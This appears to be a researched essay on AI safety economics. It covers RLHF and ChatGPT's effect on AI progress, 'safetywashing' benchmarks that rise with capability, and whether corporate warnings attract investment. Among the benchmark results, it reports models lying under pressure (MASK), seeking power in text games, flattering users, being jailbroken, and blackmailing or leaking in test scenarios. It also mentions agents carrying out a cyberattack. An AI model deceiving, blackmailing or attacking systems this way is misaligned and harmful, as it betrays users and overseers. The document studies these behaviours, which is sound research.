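Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when analysts reported that it was the fastest-growing consumer application in history. AI investment has since grown a great deal. By late 2023, Google and Amazon alone had promised Anthropic up to $6 billion. Jaan Tallinn's April 2026 figure for global investment, about $1 trillion a year, is two to five times Habryka's total for 2023. If the two totals are comparable, ChatGPT would need to have caused only 1 or 2 per cent of the increase to be responsible for $10 billion a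 year.

So $10 billion no longer looks extravagant. But most of the increase came after developers had released much more capable models, which would have attracted investors even without ChatGPT. The growth shows that investors were ready to spend far more on AI once they took it seriously, but not how long they would have taken to take it seriously without ChatGPT.

Other developers' use of RLHF is just as hard to interpret. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* reports that all the labs came to use RLHF or variants of it for systems like ChatGPT. This shows that the technique was useful, but by then OpenAI had published instructions for it, and people who had worked on it had moved to DeepMind and Anthropic. Christiano argued that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka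 answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety. Neither could point to a team that had developed RLHF without any connection to the safety community.

However, independent teams had already trained models to follow instructions before InstructGPT, using large collections of public language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 per cent of the time. The collections contained too few of the open-ended tasks that customers wanted, a gap that better supervised data could have fixed. Christiano was therefore probably right that a substitute would have arrived. Habryka may still be right that the substitute would have been worse for a while, and that a cautious company would have waited longer to release it.

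The same kind of argument applies to whole companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* guesses that removing any one company now would slow AI by less than 10 per cent, but there were fewer serious competitors in 2022.

### Later views

Christiano conceded more in an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that alignment makes AI much more usable and so contributes to other harms from AI, such as its use by authoritarian governments. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had done more harm than good by speeding up AI, though he was unsure, because it had also led governments to start preparing.

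He also thought that if developers slowed down by a year, they would later make up half to two thirds of the lost time, because easy improvements would pile up in the meantime. If faster progress now likewise means slower progress later, Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks would shrink to roughly 3 to 8. Christiano still thought alignment work was worth doing, because it would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year.

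*What just happened?*, a later history of the field, more broadly accuses OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of twisting the idea of alignment research towards boosting capabilities. Christiano had partly anticipated this in his exchange with Habryka, where he said that the big argument for a negative impact was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all, and that RLHF mattered less. His estimate of a few days covers both kinds of work, but only his own part in them.

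Christiano joined OpenAI's board in 2026. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said in November he thought AI companies should stop improving their algorithms "right now". In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He expects better ways of grading models' work, a direct continuation of RLHF, to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives each existing approach, on its own, at most a 50 per cent chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

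It therefore matters when safety researchers lost time because of ChatGPT. In his 2023 essay, Christiano expected most effective safety work to happen once AI systems were close to being dangerous, because researchers could then study the real problems. If ChatGPT only sped up progress in 2023, safety researchers lost a few weeks with models too weak to show those problems. If it made the race lastingly more intense, as Habryka feared, they are losing time now, when Christiano thinks they need it most.

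## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

Researchers judge many safety techniques by models' scores on benchmarks. If more capable models score higher on a safety benchmark anyway, capabilities research can pass for safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first systematic test of how many safety benchmarks have this problem. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

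### A single score for capability

Models that do well on one standard test tend to do well on others, so Ren and colleagues could give each model a single capability score. They ran 26 chat models on twelve tests of abilities such as general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that varied most from model to model, and took that sum as the score. It accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results. A score calculated separately for 27 base models, which have had no training as chatbots, accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in theirs.

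The next step was to rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such rankings agree. If no models are tied, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

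Here is an example with four invented models, two capability tests and three safety tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted | Weapons questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.84 | 35 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.76 | 45 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 0.76 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 1.84 | 55 | 70 | 40 |

When there are only two capability tests and they rise together, the method weights them equally. Model A is 1.34 standard deviations below average on knowledge and 1.26 below on maths, so its score is (−1.34 − 1.26)/√2 = −1.84.

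The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that C and D are swapped. Two models are each off by one rank, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/60 = 0.8. The correlation is 0 for resisting jailbreaks and −1 for missing weapons questions. A company that replaced model A with model C could announce a large gain in truthfulness without doing any safety research.

A benchmark can correlate highly with capability even when its scores barely change. If the truthfulness scores ran only from 50.1 to 50.4, the correlation could still be 0.8, but the difference would be too small to present as progress. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' post summarising their paper, pointed out that how much a score rises with capability is what matters. One of the researchers largely agreed, and said they had used correlations to have a standard measure for all the benchmarks.

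### Which scores rose and which fell

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
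| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that an AI judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | Giving replies that users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
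| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | About −0.5 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose strongly with capability. A benchmark's subject was a poor predictor of whether its scores would rise. For example, more capable models were better at recognising right and wrong in ETHICS but behaved worse in the MACHIAVELLI games. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure a benchmark's correlation with capability rather than try to deduce it.

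Even two measures of the same property can differ. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. One measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. For a model that is always equally confident, the Brier score can be written as

(a − c)² + a(1 − a),

where a is accuracy, c is confidence and a lower score is better. The first term measures calibration, but the second depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always 60 per cent confident. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model is right 90 per cent of the time but always 99 per cent confident. Its score is 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. The overconfident model wins because it knows more.

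### What a grant to raise a score pays for

Suppose a foundation pays a team to improve models' scores on a benchmark like TruthfulQA. Developers will probably raise the score anyway by building larger models, so the grant may achieve little. The team may also find that the easiest way to raise the score is to make the model more knowledgeable, in which case the foundation has paid for capabilities research. In terms of the break-even rule, the grant adds little to the rate of safety work (a) and may shorten the time available (b).

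A funder could correct for this by comparing a model's safety score with the usual score for models of the same capability. Suppose truthfulness usually rises by 5 points for each extra point of capability, and a team produces a model that is 1 point more capable and 6 points more truthful. Only 1 of those 6 points is more than the capability gain alone would predict, but a funder who looks only at the safety benchmark will credit the team with all 6.

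Ren and colleagues describe several incentives to blur the difference between safety and capabilities research. Researchers can win grants by presenting capabilities work as safety work, and companies can report rising safety scores to look responsible. Work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher also tends to count as safety research by default. Their example of a misleading score is Google DeepMind's use of one part of BBQ, a test of social bias. The questions in that part come with text that gives the answer, and BBQ's designers included them for comparison with the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Scores on these questions had a 0.77 correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues did not examine any grants, so their results show that safety funding could pay for capabilities work but not how often this happens.

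They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability, and that safety researchers focus on problems that larger models will not solve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that this may become urgent once AI systems do most AI research. Safety researchers may then get only a small share of the computing power, and could waste it on goals that amount to making AI more intelligent. Automated researchers make this accident more likely, because they pursue whatever score people give them.

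### Capability gains that improve safety

A high correlation with general capability can be good, because a model that knows more medicine will give less dangerous medical advice, even if its developers taught it medicine for other reasons. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents, but add that they can do more harm when misused. The same increase in capability that raised TruthfulQA scores also gave models more of the knowledge that WMDP tests for. Overall risk can therefore rise while many safety scores improve.

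More importantly for a funder, someone else will pay for these improvements. That is a good reason to spend safety money elsewhere, provided that the improvement arrives in time and the benchmark measures the right thing. For example, a model could learn to avoid every misconception in TruthfulQA and still lie when it had a reason to.

The results for GPQA and QuALITY are harder to interpret. Researchers use these questions in experiments on scalable oversight, for example to test whether AI help lets people find answers they could not find alone. Such experiments are meant to show how much the help improves people's judgement, whereas Ren and colleagues measured how well models answered the questions on their own. The high correlations confirm that GPQA and QuALITY test capability, but they are weak evidence for the paper's further claim that oversight methods tend to be capabilities research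 under another name.

### Comparing models and testing a method

A correlation across models also doesn't show how a particular method changes a particular model. People tend to prefer more capable chatbots, yet RLHF made people prefer GPT-3's replies without making the model larger. Ren and colleagues similarly concede that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on one model.

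They reply that researchers do not follow such rules for long. Early work on image recognition adjusted for models' general accuracy when measuring how well they handled distorted pictures, but later work gradually dropped the adjustment. They prefer benchmarks that cannot reward capability at all. This is a sensible policy for a whole field, but a funder who wants to judge one project can learn more by testing the same model before and after. Chen and colleagues did this with their automated researchers, but they were looking for lost capability, and a check for safetywashing would have to look for gains.

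The choice of models can also create a correlation. One commenter on the post noted that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. If so, safety scores would rise with capability even if capability itself did not improve safety. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could also turn from negative to positive. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not last, but defended them as a practical first step toward finding the problems that will persist as models grow.

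### Tests on newer models

Later studies confirm that some safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, but they do not support a general rule that safety scores rise with capability. The method's first step still works, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component explained 79 per cent of the variation in frontier models' scores.

Several of the same researchers later built a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a reason to say something false, such as having to write a press statement for someone who would benefit from a false claim, then asks it neutral questions to find out what it believes. The model counts as lying only if its statement under pressure contradicts its answers to the neutral questions. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with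 honesty. Part of the negative correlation may come from small models that know too little to lie, because a model with no consistent belief counted as not lying. Still, larger models clearly did not become more honest just by knowing more.

A targeted method can raise a model's honesty score on MASK without making the model larger. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B increased its share of honest answers from 54 to as much as 81 per cent.

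*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the broadest follow-up, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other kinds of safety. The pattern held separately for models released before and after October 2024. But the average difference in correlation strength was only 0.04, and the direction of the correlations varied, with more capable models doing worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

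Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning scores than to other bias scores. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model.

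A test's format also affects its results. Benchmarks in which an AI judge grades free-form answers tended to give similar results, whatever they were supposed to measure. Results from a multiple-choice test of refusal were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from other refusal tests. Some of the high correlations from 2024 may therefore reflect a shared format, since ETHICS, TruthfulQA and many of the capability tests all ask models to pick from set answers. Format can't explain all of them, because MT-Bench uses free-form answers and had a correlation of 0.79.

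Safety scores are less closely tied to capability in tests of how models act. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena. *PropensityBench* used this rating as a measure of capability, but *Safetywashing* had included the same leaderboard, under its earlier name Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark.

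*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small study can mislead. One of its benchmarks asks a model to judge whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe. A score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but this fell to 0.16 when more models were added. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, found a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability, but it covered only nine models.

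Wang and colleagues also tested models in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information. More capable models tended to behave worse, but the correlation between capability and safety weakened from −0.44 among the first 21 models to −0.16 among 40. When the researchers compared only models from the same developer, the correlation averaged −0.14. Models of similar capability from different developers often differed in safety, which fits the view that safety depends on what developers do as well as on how capable their models are, although this comparison can't identify the cause.

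*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, attacks succeeded less often where general knowledge was better, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers removed each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so a model was no harder to attack in the languages in which it was unusually knowledgeable. A funder who saw only the first correlation might expect more knowledgeable models to be safer.

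## Public warnings about AI and investment in AI companies

A safety benchmark can lead a funder to pay for capabilities by accident. Critics say that public warnings about AI also increase funding for capabilities, on a much larger scale, because investors can treat the warnings as forecasts of powerful AI. They mainly criticize Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders warn about AI while raising money to build it.

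### Advertisement or alarm

Some critics say AI companies issue warnings to raise money. Outlook Business reports that Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, called Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that builds AI a rhetorical play ahead of its share sale. "They want people to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take," Marcus said. The newsletter *RSI Is the New AGI* calls the fears "at best unrealistic and at worst self-serving".

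Other critics focus on the effect of the warnings rather than the motive. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that the people who warned most loudly about AI did more than anyone to start the AI race. Torres quotes a 2023 post in which OpenAI's Sam Altman credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in human-level AI and helping DeepMind find funding. But Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, and did not say that the warnings had these effects. The post is also about the years when hardly anyone would fund such work, so it is weak evidence about warnings made since AI became fashionable.

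David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that the public-relations theory is "demonstrably false", according to the record at openparliament.ca. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Researchers worried about the dangers of AI long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so these companies did not invent the concern, but a company could still use an old and sincere worry as an advertisement.

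A better rebuttal is that if fear sold AI, the companies with the most to gain should spread it, and most of them do the opposite. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said he never worried about the technology, and Nvidia's value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Altman's own warnings grew milder for some years as OpenAI grew. So AI companies can raise money without frightening anyone. Warnings might still help a particular company stand out, but they might also persuade governments to restrict it, which is why defenders think using them to attract investment would be foolish.

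### The 2023 letter and statement

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk was the only AI company leader to back it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no restrictions, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

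Critics can fairly point out that the leaders endorsed the warning about AI's dangers but not a pause. But anyone who thought a rival would take the lead if they paused alone would have made the same choice.

No lab paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months after signing the letter, and by mid-2024 it had raised $6 billion. Governments did more than the labs. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The UK held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023.

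It is hard to attribute any of this to the warnings. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the letter and released GPT-4 the same month as the letter, so investors and officials may have been reacting to those products. Investors also couldn't use the extinction statement to choose between companies, since rivals had all signed it.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It gave access to only about 40 companies. *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’* (Small, 2026) reports that critics called this a marketing ploy. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic said it limited access to give defenders time to fix their systems.

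The danger was real. Anthropic says the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important systems in its first weeks, faster than people could repair them. But this doesn't show whether the warning attracted investment, because the ability that makes the model dangerous also makes it valuable. Investors who became keener on Anthropic in April may have been responding to what the model could do, and might have been just as keen if Anthropic had announced it without mentioning risk.

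Holding a model back also reduces sales, though scarcity can raise demand. After a short wait, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June, just over a week after filing to sell shares (Fortune, 2026).

The government's reaction was much less welcome to the company. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the April announcement prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns (Gordon Goldstein, Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Anthropic had to suspend both models entirely for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because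 it had similar capabilities.

This is the clearest case of a warning followed by restraint. Officials might have noticed the capabilities anyway once the models were on sale, but Anthropic had told them two months earlier what to look for. The investor and former Trump adviser David Sacks has alleged that Anthropic hoped to use regulation against its rivals. If so, the plan worked badly, because Anthropic's own models were affected most.

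### The June report and the July statement

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Three days later it published the report that Marcus attacked, on how far Claude had taken over its own development. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option" to slow or pause AI development, and said it would expect to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did too. This was misreported in headlines as a call for a global pause.

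Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write the report, told Axios that its aim was to give people a sense of what was coming (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*). He also said AI progress was going to speed up, which a prospective shareholder would read as a growth forecast. The Miami Herald wrote that "the safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar".

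The report's timing is weaker evidence of a link between AI warnings and investment than it seems. Anthropic was already valued at $965 billion before the report came out (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*), so the report cannot explain that valuation. And a company that warns about AI every few months will always have a warning close to any important financial date.

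Marcus has a stronger case about the pause itself. In February, Anthropic dropped its central promise not to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". The June offer is consistent with this, but it requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody builds a way to verify that the others have stopped.

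The report may have done more to attract money to other companies. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who noticed that the latest huge funding rounds for new AI startups had gone to companies working on recursive self-improvement. The Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory for it. A warning that names a research goal and gives figures suggesting it is close could well encourage others to pursue it. But funding rounds usually take more than a few days to arrange, and OpenAI had written about the same danger in December 2025, so Anthropic's report probably did not start the trend.

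On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison later counted 1,324 signers. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause.

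Marketing is a poor explanation for this statement. Rivals signed the same text, so no company stood out, and the 267 people who signed anonymously got no publicity. Hundreds of engineers are also unlikely to have asked for outside control over their work to make the whole industry look powerful, though the industry could benefit from that impression.

The statement's influence is also hard to separate from that of the cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the company had disclosed a week earlier. The day after the statement, Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. He may well have done so without the statement, since he had called the hack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came before the statement.

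### Selling shares with a warning attached

In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. According to The State of AI, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 per cent and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Such statements were a risky way to help the IPO, if that was their purpose. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to ban superintelligence, and Sacks wanted the IPO paused until someone had investigated the researcher's claims.

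Anthropic published its prospectus in October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages describe risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic's risk section includes the concern, shared by some people inside the company, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

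On 19 November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The shares closed that day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price.

The warnings clearly didn't put investors off, but the sale can't show whether they attracted any, because there was no otherwise identical Anthropic that had kept quiet to compare it with. The 17 per cent rise doesn't show this either. Everyone knew about the warnings when the company set the offer price, so the rise mainly shows that it could have charged more. A rising market doesn't explain the demand, since US share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Revenue might explain it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) notes that in May the company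 had reported sales at a rate of $47 billion a year.

The prospectus is also weak evidence about motives, because companies include warnings in a prospectus partly for legal protection. Securities law requires them to disclose serious risks, and shareholders may sue if they leave one out.

The $81.3 billion is about 8 per cent of the $1 trillion a year that Tallinn says the world spends on building AI. If warnings were responsible for a twentieth of the $81.3 billion, or about $4 billion, and progress were proportional to spending, they would bring powerful AI forward by about a day and a half. The true figure could be lower, because some of the buyers would otherwise have put their money into other AI companies. If the same warnings raised the chance of a six-month pause by one percentage point, that would delay powerful AI by nearly two days on average. The twentieth and the percentage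 point are both invented, but they show that a small effect on governments could outweigh a fairly large effect on investors.

### What studies have measured

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for a connection between news about AI risk and share prices. Shen used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to build daily measures of four kinds of risk news: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each measure. If investors see this sensitivity as a risk, they should demand higher returns from the shares that have it.

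Only misinformation news passed this test reliably. Shares that moved most closely with it earned about half a percentage point more per month than those that moved with it least, after adjusting for standard influences on returns. But the largest peaks in "misinformation" news came from policy developments such as the EU's AI Act and US executive orders, so Shen thinks investors were responding to how clear AI policy was. The study had no usable measure of news about AI systems failing or escaping control, the category that includes most extinction warnings. It does suggest that investors pay attention to what governments do about AI, so prompting government action is one way a warning could eventually affect share prices.

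Shen also found that articles on AI risk rose from 0.31 per cent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with a sharp increase after 2022. Investment in AI also grew rapidly in this period. The two trends would appear strongly correlated, but ChatGPT could explain both.

There is better evidence that warnings change what people believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk about AI risk at Harvard University. The median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent, with the largest changes among people who knew least about the subject. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The audience had chosen to attend, and their beliefs that evening may not have affected how they voted or invested.

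None of these studies isolates the effect of warnings on investment. An event study could come closer. Economists use a company's past share prices to predict its return on a given day from the return of the whole market, and treat the rest as the effect of that day's news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here α is the company's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly its return follows the market's. If α is 0, β is 1.5 and the market falls by 1 per cent, the shares should fall by 1.5 per cent. If they fall by only 0.5 per cent after a warning, the abnormal return is 1 percentage point. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses regressions like this to study what investors believe about AI. Nobody could use this method on Anthropic's shares until they began trading in November 2026.

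A single warning can't show whether warnings affect share prices, because prices move every day anyway. If the unexplained daily movement is typically 3 per cent, a researcher would need about 36 separate warnings to detect an average effect of 1 per cent. The researcher would have to exclude warnings that arrive with a new model, because the model could also move the price. Resignations and open letters would be more useful, since they seldom come with news of a product.

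An experiment could more cleanly separate how investors respond to the danger of AI models from how they respond to the models' power. Researchers would randomly assign investors to four groups and give them all the same description of an AI company. One group would read only the description, the second would also see evidence of what the company's models can do, the third would see a warning from its chief executive instead of the evidence, and the fourth would see both. Everyone would then divide a sum of money between the company and a general share fund, and say whether they supported regulating AI. If warnings attract money only by signalling that a company's models are powerful, they should raise investment among people who have not seen the evidence and make little difference to those who have. The answers on regulation would show how much political support the company lost by issuing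 the warning.

### Warnings and the race with China

Warnings can also speed up AI development by influencing governments. An official who becomes convinced that AI will be extremely powerful may decide to restrict it, or to make sure that a rival country doesn't get it first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that US officials and AI companies use the goal of beating rivals to resist regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related argument that many who promote the idea of an AI race benefit from it through investment and looser rules, and that China does not describe its own AI development as a race.

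Both works document what politicians and companies say, but neither measures how much those statements speed up AI development. A government that wanted light regulation for other reasons could have found other arguments for it.

The effect of a warning probably depends on the danger it describes. Speeding up AI development at home makes things worse if the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, but it looks like the solution if the danger is that an authoritarian state builds the strongest models. Anthropic has issued both kinds of warning. Its June report never mentions China, as Goldstein notes, but in July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned again about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States. A company also can't choose how people use its warnings. Goldstein thought Anthropic was right to raise the alarm in June, but brought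 up China as perhaps the greatest obstacle to acting on it.

### What warnings have cost the companies

On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing the most advanced models any further, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings as evidence. California is also suing OpenAI. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sanders describes that suit as being about "knowingly" building models without safeguards.

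Public warnings are legally risky because a company that has said for years that its product could be catastrophic will find it hard to argue that it didn't know. Still, Anthropic's record sale a week after the nonprofits' suit suggests that investors did not expect a court to halt its research.

It is less clear that warnings led to the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry. The agency, which protects consumers, has demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic says the inquiry could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models. The incidents would probably have drawn the agency's attention whatever the companies had said about extinction, although the companies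 often disclosed the incidents themselves.

Anthropic's largest dispute with the government arose because it acted on its concerns and refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If Anthropic had only wanted to look responsible, it could have done so with less harm to its business.

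These drawbacks make it hard to argue that warnings are simply good for business. The prospectus and the disclosures about hacking gave the public information it could not have got elsewhere, but they also gave opponents material to use in court. If lawyers come to see candour as the main legal risk, companies could say less about the danger while building the same systems.

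## Mathematical models of safety effort and the pace of AI

Founding a company, publishing a technique or issuing a warning can change both how much safety work people do and how long they have to do it. Mathematical models can show how these changes combine, but they need estimates of current spending on safety and capabilities. Those estimates differ enormously, mainly because people count different things.

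### Money, computing power and people

Jaan Tallinn puts annual spending at about $1 trillion for building AI and less than $1 billion for making it safe, a ratio of more than 1,000 to 1. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one week (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026), which implies a ratio of about 16 to 1 between other compute and safety compute within the company. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that this estimate relies on best-effort labels.

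Tallinn's figure for safety probably leaves out much of the compute that companies use. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Gan cites an estimate that about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025. If that share held in 2026, and OpenAI gave safety 6 per cent of its research and development compute, the same share as Anthropic, its safety compute alone would cost $1.5 billion.

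Researchers' time is harder to estimate. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to classify companies' research outputs by their titles. According to the analysis, Google DeepMind's index of papers shouldn't be compared with posts on the OpenAI and Anthropic websites, and the safety share of DeepMind's papers is a better guide to how researchers spend their time. Counting titles also gives a short post as much weight as a year-long project.

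The ratio matters for judging a new company. Suppose both kinds of research advance in proportion to spending, and the company raises the world's safety spending by a fraction a and its capabilities spending by a fraction c. This multiplies the safety work done before AI reaches a given level by (1 + a)/(1 + c), so the company helps only if it spends a larger share of its research budget on safety than the world already does.

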